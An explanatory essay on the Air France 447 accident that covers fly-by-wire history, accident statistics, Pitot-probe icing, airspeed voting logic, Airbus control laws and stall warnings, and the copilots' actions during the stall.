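# Air France 447 and failures that appear late in the life of an automated technology

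## Fly-by-wire airliners and their safety record before 2009

Air France flight 447 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic early the next morning, killing all 228 people aboard. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, a twin-engined long-haul airliner with fly-by-wire controls. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilots' inputs go to computers as electrical signals, and the computers move the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigators, ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that sense airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, the flight controls switched to a fallback mode with fewer protections, and the copilots let the aircraft enter a stall that lasted until it hit the sea, a little over four minutes after the first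 wrong speed reading.

Airlines had flown fly-by-wire aircraft for about two decades by 2009, when the crew of Air France 447 stalled an A330. The first fly-by-wire Airbus, the A320, entered airline service in 1988, followed by the A330 in 1994 and Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, in 1995. Explaining how a crew could stall such an aircraft requires some aerodynamics and terminology.

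### Lift, angle of attack and stall

A wing makes lift by turning air downwards. Engineers write the amount as

L = ½ρV² · S · C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed through it, S the area of the wing and C_L the lift coefficient. That coefficient depends mostly on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In steady level flight the lift has to equal the weight, so a pilot who slows down must raise the angle of attack to make up for the lost speed.

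Increasing the angle of attack adds lift only up to a critical angle. Beyond it the wing stalls, meaning that the air no longer follows its upper surface, the lift coefficient falls and drag rises steeply. A wing can stall even when the engines are running perfectly. Pilots recover by reducing the angle of attack, normally by pushing the nose down and accepting a loss of height.

Angle of attack is easy to confuse with pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon. When the nose points 10 degrees up, an aircraft climbing at 7 degrees meets the air at 3 degrees (ignoring the small angle between the wing and the fuselage). If the aircraft is instead sinking along a path 30 degrees below the horizon, it meets the air at 40 degrees, well past the angle at which the wing stalls. The view of the horizon is the same in both cases. The A330's displays did not show pilots the angle of attack directly.

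At cruising height, an airliner has only a small margin before the stall warning. For an A330 at Mach 0.8, or eight-tenths of the speed of sound, BEA put the warning at about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruise angle of attack. This is equivalent to about 40 knots, because each extra degree at that height corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots. During take-off or approach, a degree corresponds to only about 5 knots.

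### Measuring airspeed

An airliner cannot measure its speed through the air directly, so its computers calculate it from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a forward-facing tube, measures total pressure, which is the pressure of the still air plus the extra pressure created by the aircraft's motion through it. Sensors elsewhere on the aircraft measure static pressure, which is the pressure of the still air alone. At low speeds the difference between the two is roughly ½ρV², which also appears in the lift equation. At jet speeds the computers correct for the compression of the air.

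The A330 has three Pitot probes and six static sensors, which feed three independent computing channels. Electric heaters keep the probes clear of ice. The fly-by-wire computers, engine controls and autopilot all use the speeds that the channels calculate, so an error common to several probes can affect these systems as well as the speed display.

### Autopilot, autothrust and flight director

An ordinary flight uses three automatic functions: the autopilot, autothrust and the flight director. The autopilot steers the aircraft to hold a height, heading or route that the crew has selected. Autothrust sets engine power. It either varies the power to hold a chosen speed or fixes the power, at idle for example, so that speed depends on pitch. Its behaviour depends on the vertical mode, which is the kind of climb or descent that the crew has selected. The flight director only displays guidance.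 It draws two bars on each pilot's main display, one for pitch and one for roll, which form a centred cross when the aircraft is on the path that the computers have calculated. A pilot flying by hand can follow the bars, and the autopilot follows the same guidance.

On the A330, either of two computers can perform all three functions, and each computer needs consistent data from at least two of the three airspeed channels. Air France's manual, as BEA quoted it, described an automatic system as an aid and told crews to disconnect any system whose behavior they did not expect and could not immediately explain.

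### Control laws, and why normal law hides the stall

Even with the autopilot off, computers on an Airbus turn the pilot's side-stick movements into positions for the control surfaces, using a set of rules called a control law. The A330 has three main control laws.

Normal law applies when everything works. Pulling or pushing the stick commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, and moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. The computers also limit pitch, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack. When they reject some of their data, they switch to alternate law, which has fewer protections. In direct law, the stick sets the position of the control surfaces and the protections are gone.

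The limit on angle of attack matters most here. If a pilot in normal law pulls the stick fully back and holds it there, the nose rises, the speed falls and the angle of attack grows until the computers stop it at a ceiling that Airbus set below the stalling angle. The aircraft descends if the engines do not give enough thrust to stay level, but the wing does not stall. BEA stated that the A330 cannot stall while this protection works, even with the stick held fully back.

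A pilot could therefore spend a whole career in normal law and never encounter a stall in airline service. In alternate and direct law, a warning replaces the stall protection. A synthetic voice repeats the word "stall", accompanied by a cricket-like sound and a light, and the pilot must now prevent the stall instead of the computers.

Boeing chose differently for the 777, whose pilots can override the protection by pulling hard enough. Both manufacturers were trying to prevent loss of control in flight, and the A320's early record in this respect was fairly good, since its first accidents were of other kinds.

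### Four early accidents

The A320 had been in service for only a few months when an Air France crew crashed one at an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France, on 26 June 1988. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, the crew had planned a slow pass at 100 feet followed by a fast one, and three of the 136 people aboard died. The investigating commission, in findings reproduced by Aviation Safety Network, concluded that the aircraft crashed because it flew lower than the surrounding obstacles and slowed towards its maximum possible angle of attack with its engines at idle, and because the crew applied go-around power too late.

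On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. The autothrust was holding the engines at idle for a descent when the crew needed it to maintain the approach speed, and they noticed the falling speed too late. Most likely, a pilot had set a target altitude instead of the intended rate of descent.

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into high ground while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) examines the crash. The best-known explanation, never proved, is that the crew entered "33" for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where that meant 3,300 feet per minute, a descent several times too steep.

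On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed fast at Warsaw on a wet runway with an unexpected tailwind. It ran off the end and caught fire, and two people died. The computers blocked the thrust reversers and the lift-dumping panels until they detected that the aircraft was firmly on the ground, and the light touchdown delayed that by about nine seconds.

At Bangalore and, probably, Mont Sainte-Odile, the pilots misunderstood the automation, believing that the aircraft was in one mode when it was in another. At Warsaw, the computers applied a reasonable rule, meant to prevent reverse thrust in the air, to a landing that it did not fit. Habsheim is harder to classify. The commission did not list a misunderstanding of the automation among the causes, but a crew that planned to fly so slowly and so low was relying on the angle-of-attack limit, which prevents a stall but cannot lift an aircraft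 over trees when the engines are at idle.

All four accidents happened within about five years of the A320's introduction. People generally expect such accidents with a new technology. Pilots were learning unfamiliar modes, and designers were finding out which situations they had not foreseen.

### Accident rates by generation

The manufacturers themselves compile the most cited figures. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), with data to the end of 2025, sorts Western-built jets into four generations by cockpit and control technology and gives a ten-year moving average of the accident rate for each.

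| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 (last value, early 1980s) |
| 2 | 1964 | More capable autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 (last value, about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warning | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 (2025) |

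Airbus reports that the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight, a category that includes stalls, is 91% lower for generation 4 airliners than for generation 3.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) allows a rough check. Boeing counts accidents by aircraft type, not by generation, but the types that both companies cover and that Airbus places in generation 4 have had 21 fatal hull losses since 1988 (a hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or not worth repairing). Divided by the 293 million flights that Airbus counts for the generation, that is about 0.07 per million flights for the whole period. A recent ten-year average of 0.04 is consistent with this if the rate has been falling.

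The numbers hold up, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to fly-by-wire. The rates for the two oldest generations come from earlier decades, when airports, training and navigation were different. Only the rates for generations 3 and 4 cover the same recent ten years, and even that comparison is loose. All three of the fatal accidents that Airbus counted for 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft: a regional jet that collided with an army helicopter, a 32-year-old cargo 747 that left the runway and struck a vehicle, and a 34-year-old cargo MD-11 that lost an engine on take-off. Stall protection seems unlikely to have helped in any of them. Airbus also defined the generations itself. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, in generation 3, and Airbus aircraft made 79% of the generation 4 flights in 2025.

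Airbus and Boeing both exclude some events from their accident counts. Airbus counts only revenue flights, which excludes test, training and ferry flights, and it omits sabotage, terrorism, military action and suicide. Boeing includes training and maintenance flights but excludes experimental tests and hostile acts. Both omit accidents whose cause is still undetermined, so neither count includes the Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, although the 787 is a generation 4 aircraft. The most relevant omission for flight 447 is that a brief loss of airspeed readings does not count as an accident if the aircraft then flies on normally, with nobody hurt and nothing damaged.

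### The record in May 2009

The edition that Boeing issued in July 2009, with data to the end of 2008, comes closest to what an informed observer could have known just before the accident. By the end of 2008, the A320 family had suffered ten hull losses with deaths, a rate of 0.24 per million departures. Its closest rival, the conventionally controlled Boeing 737-300, -400 and -500, had a rate of 0.30, a difference small enough to be chance. These aircraft were of similar size and age to the A320 family, which makes them a fairer comparison than all jets since 1959, whose rate of 0.87 includes the very poor record of the 1960s.

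The safety records of the larger fly-by-wire types looked even better. Boeing listed no hull losses for the A330, two for the four-engined A340 and one for the 777, none of them fatal. The A330 count excluded a prototype that crashed at Toulouse on 30 June 1994 during a test of its behaviour after an engine failure, killing all seven people aboard, and two parked A330s destroyed in an attack on Colombo airport in 2001. In October 2008 a Qantas A330 in cruise pitched down abruptly without any command from its pilots, injuring many of the people aboard, some seriously. But no A330 had had a fatal accident in airline service.

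In May 2009, airlines and regulators could look back on 21 years of fly-by-wire airliner service. The early accidents had been explained, and the newer types had almost no serious losses. But a low accident count is weaker evidence about rare failures than it appears, and this one excluded incidents in which crews lost their airspeed readings and then recovered them. It is therefore an open question whether the risk of fly-by-wire flight was known by then and had stabilized.

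## How ice in the speed probes switched off the autopilot and the stall protection

Shortly after 2:00 UTC, flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet through the belt of storms near the equator. A cluster of storm clouds about 400 kilometres wide lay across its planned route. BEA investigators could not conclude from satellite images that the storms were exceptional, and they found no fault in the engines or in the system that heats the speed probes. Yet within about seven seconds, starting at 2:10:03, the aircraft lost its autopilot, stall protection and autothrust, each because of a rule that the designers had written for bad speed data.

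### Ice crystals in a heated tube

Research on aircraft icing long focused on supercooled water, droplets that stay liquid below 0°C and freeze when they touch a cold surface. BEA thought that flight 447 could have met only small amounts of it at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals bounce off the cold skin of an aircraft and the nose of a Pitot probe, so no ice shows on the outside, but some fly into the open end of the tube.

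The air inside a Pitot tube is almost still, because it can leave only through small drain holes. Ice crystals are far denser than air and keep moving, so they collect inside. The heating meant to protect the probe also helps them stick. *An enthalpy-based model for the physics of ice crystal icing* (2024) describes how crystals melt, stick and build up on the warm metal inside jet engine compressors. A NASA study, *Air Data Probe Anomalies in Flight Through Measured High Ice Water Content*, describes a similar sequence in probes. Crystals melt fully or partly in the heated inlet, and the water may then refreeze and block the total pressure completely.

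The heater and drain holes can remove only so much ice per second. As a simplified balance, the mass m of ice in the tube changes at the rate

dm/dt = c · V · A − r

where c is the mass of ice in each cubic metre of air, V the speed of the aircraft, A the area of the opening and r the rate at which the probe can melt and drain ice. In thin cloud the inflow stays below r and nothing accumulates. In a dense patch of crystals the inflow exceeds r and the blockage grows. Once the aircraft leaves the patch, the same heater clears the tube without any help from the crew. BEA put the usual duration at one or two minutes, which at cruising speed means roughly 14 to 28 kilometres of flight. It also studied thirteen earlier events on A330s and the closely related A340, and the longest continuous loss of speed among them lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds.

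A probe can therefore fail in this way even when no part of it is broken. *Pitot Probe and Total Air Temperature (TAT) Probe Ice Crystal Icing Impact* (2023), which presents newer probes made by Collins Aerospace, describes probes in such clouds as "overwhelmed". The problem was not new in 2009. HAIC's *Final Report Summary*, from a European research project on high-altitude ice crystals, lists heated probes and engines as the most vulnerable parts of an aircraft and dates incidents near deep storm clouds to at least the early 1990s.

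Crews get little warning. In the thirteen earlier events, they reported no significant radar returns on their chosen path, although they had identified active storms nearby or lower down. In all but one of the events, the air temperature on the flight recorders rose by ten to twenty degrees, sometimes before the speed readings went wrong. One explanation, from the NASA study, is that melted ice can run close to the temperature probe's sensing element and push its reading towards 0°C.

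### From pressure to airspeed

An aircraft's computers obtain the Mach number M from the ratio of total pressure Pt to static pressure Ps. At speeds below that of sound, the relation is

Pt / Ps = (1 + 0.2 M²)^3.5

Total pressure is about 1.52 times static pressure at Mach 0.8 and about 1.06 times at Mach 0.3. When ice blocks the probe's inlet, the pressure in the tube can fall until it is close to static pressure. If seven-eighths of the difference between total and static pressure is lost, an aircraft flying at Mach 0.8 will show a speed of Mach 0.3.

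The speed in knots on the pilots' displays is calibrated airspeed, the speed that would produce the same pressure difference at sea level. With pressures in hectopascals, it is

V_c = 661.5 · √(5 · [((Pt − Ps)/1013.25 + 1)^(2/7) − 1])

Static pressure at 35,000 feet is about 238 hectopascals, so the difference Pt − Ps is about 125 hectopascals at Mach 0.8 and 15 at Mach 0.3. The formula gives speeds of 272 and 97 knots for these differences. These are the speeds in the BEA's worked example, in which an A330-200 is flying into a 30-knot headwind and ice in a probe makes its Mach number appear to drop from 0.8 to 0.3.

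| Quantity | True value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Calibrated airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside air temperature | −54°C | −31°C |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Wind | 30 knots, headwind | 249 knots, tailwind |

The displayed altitude changes even though ice has not touched the static sensors. On the A330-200, those sensors sit where the pressure is slightly higher than in the undisturbed air. The computers correct for this by an amount that depends on the Mach number, so a false Mach number makes the correction wrong. In the conditions of flight 447, the error was 300 to 350 feet in the two channels that normally feed the pilots' displays and about 80 feet in the third. The drop in displayed altitude also made the displayed vertical speed briefly indicate a descent.

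The computers calculate wind by comparing ground speed with true airspeed. Ground speed comes from inertial sensors (gyroscopes and accelerometers), which do not depend on the outside air, and it stayed correct at 431 knots in BEA's example. The true airspeed was wrong, so the computers calculated a false tailwind of 249 knots.

### How the computers compare three speeds

The captain's Pitot probe feeds airspeed channel 1, the first officer's probe feeds channel 2 and the standby probe feeds channel 3. Channel 3 shares its sensors with a small standby instrument. Electronic modules near the probes turn the pressures into electrical signals, which a computer in each channel uses to calculate a speed. All three speeds go to the flight control computers and to the guidance computers, which run the autopilot, autothrust and flight director.

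The flight control computers need one speed to work with, and they choose it by a vote:

1. As long as the three speeds roughly agree, the computers use the median, or middle value.
2. If one speed deviates too far from the other two, the computers reject it and use the average of the remaining pair.
3. If the remaining two then disagree by too much, the computers reject both and switch to the version of alternate law called alternate 2.
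4. A separate check watches the voted speed itself. If it falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers switch to alternate 2 as well.

The median handles a single bad probe. With readings of 60, 274 and 275 knots, the average would be 203, but the median is 274, so the aircraft flies on as before while the computers discard the 60. The separate check covers the case in which several probes go wrong together but still agree, which comparing them would miss. To lose 30 knots in one second, an aircraft would have to decelerate at about 1.6 times the acceleration of gravity, which no airliner does in cruise, so a drop that fast is almost certainly a measurement error.

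The guidance computers need two valid channels. They do their own check of each channel by measuring how far its values differ from those of the others.

### Three identical probes in one cloud

This kind of voting works only if most of the probes are right, because comparing the probes with one another cannot show which one is correct. If two probes ice up and the readings become 100, 120 and 275 knots, the median is 120, but the correct reading is the outlier, 275.

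BEA reconstructed the order of events on flight 447 from the flight recorder and the memory of the guidance computers. The speed reading on channel 2 fell between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05, and the reading on channel 1 fell for less than one second, from 2:10:04 to 2:10:05. With two of the three speeds low, the autopilot disconnected, and a monitor designed for blocked Pitot probes switched the flight controls to alternate 2B, a variant of alternate 2, where they stayed. The pattern fits the 30-knot check, since a second false reading lowers the median at once. Channel 3 fell at 2:10:07 and channel 1 fell again a second later. The autothrust also disconnected, and the flight director bars disappeared. The speed displayed on the captain's side dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

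The blockages cleared quickly. The left-hand speed was correct again after 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds were valid and consistent within about a minute of the first fault. Even so, Flight 447 remained in alternate law 2B until it hit the sea. In twelve of the thirteen earlier events, the aircraft also stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause disables several redundant parts at about the same time. Its effect on the odds is large. Suppose that each probe has a chance p of icing up on a given flight. If the probes failed independently, the chance of losing two or more would be about 3p². If instead a fraction β of blockages comes from a cloud that blocks them all, the chance is closer to

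3p² + βp

If p is 1 in 10,000 and β is one-tenth, figures chosen only for illustration, independent failures would disable two or more probes about once in 33 million flights. The shared cloud would do so once in 100,000 flights, more than 300 times as often. A fourth probe of the same design would hardly change the shared-cloud rate.

Airbus gave each group of probes its own heating computer and each of the three channels its own processor, so a burnt-out heater or a failed circuit would normally have affected only one speed. But the probes had the same design and met the same air within the same few seconds. Protecting against a common cause of failure requires a source of information that fails for different reasons. The A330 had two such sources, the inertial sensors and the angle-of-attack sensors, but the voting on airspeed did not use them.

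### What alternate 2B removed and kept

An Airbus keeps some of its usual handling when it loses normal law. On flight 447, the rest of the handling changed and the limits no longer applied.

| Function | Normal law | Alternate 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Stick forward or back | Commands a load factor | Commands a load factor |
| Stick to the side | Commands a rate of roll | Moves the ailerons and spoilers directly |
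| Automatic trimming | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on pitch and bank | Yes | No |
| Limit on angle of attack | Yes | No, replaced by a stall warning |

With direct roll control, the aircraft responded to sideways stick movements in a way that pilots seldom experienced at cruising height. In normal law, the computers work out how far to move the surfaces so that a given stick movement produces the same rate of roll at any speed. In alternate 2B, the pilot has to judge how far to move them. The change came at a bad time, because a gust tilted the aircraft to the right just as the autopilot disconnected, banking it about 8 degrees in two seconds.

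Pitch control, by contrast, felt normal, which made it deceptive. With the stick centred, the computers keep lift equal to weight. A conventionally controlled aircraft tends to lower its nose as it slows down, and the pilot must pull increasingly hard to prevent this. The pilot of an A330 in alternate 2B lacks that cue, because the computers raise the angle of attack to make up for the lost speed, and automatic trimming gradually changes the angle of the horizontal tail so that the pilot need not hold the stick back. After the main stall warning began on flight 447, the tail moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. Normal law would have stopped the angle of attack from rising far enough to stall the wing.

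The loss of autothrust also left the aircraft with too little power to maintain its speed. When autothrust disconnects by itself, the A330 freezes engine power at its current value until a pilot moves the thrust levers or presses a disconnect button. The crew had just selected a slightly lower cruising speed, and autothrust had reduced power to reach it. The engines therefore froze at 84% on the fan-speed scale that pilots use to set power, while level flight at that height required about 95%. Thirteen seconds passed before a pilot reset the power. An A330 left alone in this state would have lost speed slowly.

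### A stall warning that depended on speed

With the limit on angle of attack gone, the stall warning was the main protection left against a stall. In alternate law, a marker on the speed scale normally also shows the speed at which the warning will sound, but it disappears when the flight control computers reject the speed channels. The pilots of flight 447 had the warning's voice and cricket sound, and later the shaking of the aircraft, to alert them to the stall.

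The stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack exceeds a threshold. Because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when it flies faster relative to the speed of sound, the threshold falls as the Mach number rises. It stays constant up to about Mach 0.3, falls almost linearly to about Mach 0.75 and then drops more steeply to Mach 0.82. An A330 in cruise therefore has a margin of only about 1.5 degrees before the warning sounds. The warning sounded in nine of the thirteen earlier events, and BEA could explain every case by the small margin and the turbulence. Only one of the nine warnings followed a distinct movement of the controls.

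The computers set the stall warning threshold using the highest of the three Mach numbers, which is cautious because one working probe is enough to keep the threshold low. When ice blocked all three probes, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. The warning sounded twice just after the autopilot disconnected, for 0.9 and 0.4 seconds. BEA compared the recorded angles of attack with the threshold that the true speed would have given. It found that the second warning would have lasted about two seconds longer, and another would have sounded from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19.

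A different rule silenced the stall warning later, after the ice had gone. If the measured speed in all three channels is below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning cannot sound. This rule is sensible for an aircraft moving slowly on the ground, where the angle-of-attack sensors have too little airflow to give a proper reading and could trigger false alarms. But Flight 447 was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Air struck the forward-facing tubes at a steep slant, so the measured speeds fell sharply even though the aircraft was moving fast.

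The main stall warning began at 2:10:51, sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. One of the pilots later pushed the nose down, which was the right direction, but as the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted. It came on again ten times after 2:11:45. As at Warsaw in 1993, a reasonable rule did not fit the situation. Flying magazine reported that BEA later called for a review of how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds.

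### Why the flight director bars came back

The flight director bars vanish when both guidance computers find fewer than two valid speed channels, but the flight director stays switched on and its buttons remain lit. Once two channels have agreed again for about one second, the bars return without any action by the crew. The autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot presses a button.

On flight 447 the probes blocked and cleared at different times, so the number of airspeed channels that agreed kept changing. The BEA recalculated when the flight director bars were visible in the first minute and a half and what commands they displayed.

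| Time when bars were visible | Vertical guidance |
|---|---|
| Before 2:10:08 | Hold the cruise altitude |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruise altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

By 2:10:23 the pilot's movements of the stick had the aircraft climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute, and the flight director came back in a mode that holds a vertical speed. Its target matched the current rate of climb, which nobody on board had selected, so it was now set to maintain a climb that it should have corrected. The pitch bar at first indicated a lower nose and then a higher one. At that height an A330 can climb so fast only by losing speed, so anyone who followed the bar would have been flying towards a stall.

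The flight director bars look the same in every mode, and only a line of abbreviations at the top of the display identifies the mode. A pilot who does not read it may assume that the bars still lead back to the cruise altitude. For this reason, the procedure for unreliable airspeed requires crews to switch the flight director off. BEA considered it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow the bars.

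Matching speeds from two channels are also weaker evidence than they appear, because two blocked probes can give the same wrong speed. In two of the thirteen earlier events, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speeds matched but were both wrong.

### Whether the computers should have handed over control

The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, described the flight control system as "reacting as designed" when it rejected the speed readings, but this leaves open whether Airbus had chosen the right design.

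There is good evidence for disconnecting the automatic systems. An autopilot using a false speed can move the control surfaces by amounts that suit 100 knots when the aircraft is flying at 270, and BEA gave this warning about the crews who re-engaged theirs. Autothrust is no safer, since in two of the earlier events it stayed connected and engine fan speed swung between 48% and 100%. Keeping the stall protection would also have been difficult, although the angle-of-attack sensors were working. The stalling angle depends on the Mach number, so a limit based on a false low value would have allowed too large an angle of attack at cruising speed. If the limit had assumed the highest possible Mach number, the protection could have pushed the nose down when the aircraft was in no danger.

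Pilots can manage without airspeed readings for a few minutes. The procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on the fact that a known pitch angle and engine setting together give a roughly known speed. BEA's simulation of about the first 50 seconds suggests that if nobody had moved the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

If the emergency requires only a fixed pitch and a fixed thrust, a computer could hold both. The A330's inertial sensors were still measuring pitch and bank correctly, and the engines were working normally. An automatic mode that kept the wings level, held a safe pitch and set suitable power would have given the crew a minute or two to work out what had happened, by which time the probes would probably have cleared. Even a crude limit, set somewhat too high, might have kept flight 447's angle of attack from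 exceeding 35 degrees. Such a mode would bring its own risks, mainly that it might engage when the measured speeds were correct. But the flight control computers already relied on a monitor for this kind of icing when they removed protections.

The flight computers had detected the airspeed problem but did not display a message telling the crew that the airspeeds were unreliable. The warning screen listed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. BEA concluded that the crew received no explicit indication that would have let them diagnose the problem quickly and accurately.

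The automation was right to stop flying on false speeds, but the way it handed over control was much less sound. Within a few seconds, the pilots had an aircraft with unfamiliar roll control, too little power for level flight, no stall protection, and guidance that could return without the pilots asking for it. Airbus was counting on them to take over when automation stopped, recognise the problem and apply the right procedure.

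All thirteen earlier flights stayed within safe limits and, apart from five deliberate descents, within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. Yet BEA found no sign that any of the crews had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four had not identified the problem correctly. Most had kept the nose near its cruising position or descended a little until the speed readings returned.

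## What the pilots did in the last four minutes, and why

Unlike most of the thirteen earlier crews, the pilot at the controls of flight 447 raised the nose. Within about a minute the aircraft had climbed nearly 3,000 feet and stalled, and it was still stalled when it hit the sea three and a half minutes later.

### The crew before the speeds failed

Three pilots shared the flight so that each could rest. The captain, aged 58, left the cockpit to two copilots at 2:01:58, about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying, who handles the controls, was 32, sat on the right and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The pilot not flying, who monitors and assists, was 37, had taken the captain's seat on the left and had 4,479 hours on the type. The captain had implied that the less experienced copilot would stand in for him, but he said this before the other copilot arrived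 and never repeated it to both. BEA observed that leadership then passed to the copilot in the left seat without either pilot saying so.

The pilot flying was uneasy about the storms. From 1:35 he kept bringing up climbing above the cloud, which the warm air made difficult, and the captain hardly responded. At 2:08, after adjusting the weather radar, the pilot not flying suggested going a little to the left. The crew turned 12 degrees and slowed to about Mach 0.8. Nobody mentioned that ice crystals might make them lose their airspeed readings. Investigators could not establish how the pilots had slept in Rio, but they heard no sign of drowsiness on the voice recording.

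### The climb

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and the pilot flying announced that he had the controls. A gust was rolling the aircraft to the right. He moved the stick sideways almost from stop to stop and pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The stall warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time, and the pilot not flying asked what it was.

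At 2:10:16 the pilot not flying said they had lost the speeds, then mentioned alternate law. He read out messages from the warning screen in no clear order and switched on the wing anti-icing. At 2:10:27, according to *Sustained Stall* (2012) by Lacagnina, he noticed the climb and twice told his colleague to go back down. The pilot flying pushed the stick forward several times, which slowed the climb but did not stop it. At 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display became correct again after 29 seconds of false readings. It showed 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before the disconnection, and the aircraft was at about 37,000 feet.

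An aircraft that climbs faster than its engines can lift it pays for the height with speed. If thrust and drag roughly cancel, the exchange is

½V₁² = ½V₂² + gh

where V₁ and V₂ are the true airspeeds before and after the climb, g is the acceleration of gravity and h the height gained. At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet, an A330 has a true airspeed of about 461 knots. After rising 2,000 feet it would be down to about 409, which the pilots' displays would show as roughly 229 knots. That is close to the recorded 223, so the climb used up most of the lost speed and the low engine power accounts for little of it.

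The situation briefly improved. By 2:10:49 the pitch had fallen to just over 6 degrees, the wings were under control and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. But the aircraft was still climbing and slowing, and at 2:10:51 the main stall warning began. The pilot flying moved the thrust levers to the setting for take-off or an abandoned landing, and pulled the stick back. Pilots typically learn this response for stalls near the ground, as Lacagnina explains, but at this height only pushing the nose down would have helped.

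The aircraft began to vibrate two seconds after the warning started. By 2:10:57 the angle of attack had reached 10 degrees. Airbus test pilots who flew at that angle for the investigation found the shaking strong enough to deter them from pulling back further on the stick. About fifteen seconds after the warning began, all three airspeed displays correctly showed 185 knots. The aircraft peaked near 38,000 feet with its pitch and angle of attack both at 16 degrees.

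### The descent

At 2:11:37 the pilot not flying said "controls to the left" and pressed the button that gives his stick priority. The pilot flying took priority back almost at once, without saying anything. Five seconds later the captain returned. The measured speeds then became invalid, and the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. The captain therefore lost the clearest clue to the problem just after he arrived. The aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet per minute, its angle of attack was above 40 degrees, and it was rolling by up to 40 degrees.

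The copilots told the captain they had lost control, and he did not identify the stall either. The BEA thought that by then only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered. The pilot flying held the stick hard left and nose-up for about 30 seconds. By 2:12:02 the thrust levers were at idle, and both copilots said they had no valid displays. About fifteen seconds later the pilot flying pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the stall warning started again.

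The angle of attack never fell below 35 degrees while the sensors could measure it validly. At 2:13:32 the pilot flying said they were about to reach 10,000 feet. About fifteen seconds later both copilots moved their sticks at the same time, and the pilot flying told his colleague to take the controls. Ground proximity warnings began at 2:14:17.

The recordings end at 2:14:28, with the nose 16.2 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft falling at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots. Its speed over the ground was 107 knots, so, ignoring wind, it was descending at about 45 degrees and the air met the wing at an angle of around 60 degrees.

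### Six events and one simulation

BEA summarised the accident as a succession of six events:

1. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law.
2. Inappropriate control inputs destabilised the flight path.
3. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it.
4. The pilot not flying noticed the deviation late, and the pilot flying corrected it too little.
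5. The crew did not recognise the approach to the stall or react at once, and the aircraft left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely.
6. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and so took no action that could have ended it.

The evidence for the second event is particularly strong. Investigators put the recorded stick and thrust movements into a computer model of the A330 and compared the simulated flight with the real one from 2:10:00 to 2:10:54, after which the aircraft was outside the range that test flights had covered. With the inputs of the pilot flying, the simulated aircraft climbed as the real one had, and turbulence added only small variations in lift. Without any inputs, it gradually rolled further to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. A separate simulation of the flight control computers matched the recorded movements of the tail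 surfaces to the end of the flight, so there is no sign that the computers misread the stick.

The list describes what the crew did without explaining it. The explanations that follow concern different moments, and several can be true together.

### Surprise and overload

The BEA found the first pull fairly easy to understand. Just before the autopilot disconnected, turbulence had lowered the nose by about 2 degrees. The false Mach number then made the displays show a loss of about 300 feet and a descent of about 600 feet per minute. A pilot who wanted to hold his altitude would pull back. The pilot flying was also startled, already anxious, and handling an unfamiliar roll response at a height where he had little practice.

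The investigators were less sure why he kept pulling, and he never said what he was trying to do. They ruled out a badly adjusted seat with reasonable certainty. They also checked whether he tended to pull by accident when moving the stick sideways, and found no sign of it in the control check before take-off. He may have been concentrating on roll, speed or the warning screen, or he may have half-consciously carried out the climb he had wanted for half an hour. The clear sky at the edge of the cloud may also have attracted him.

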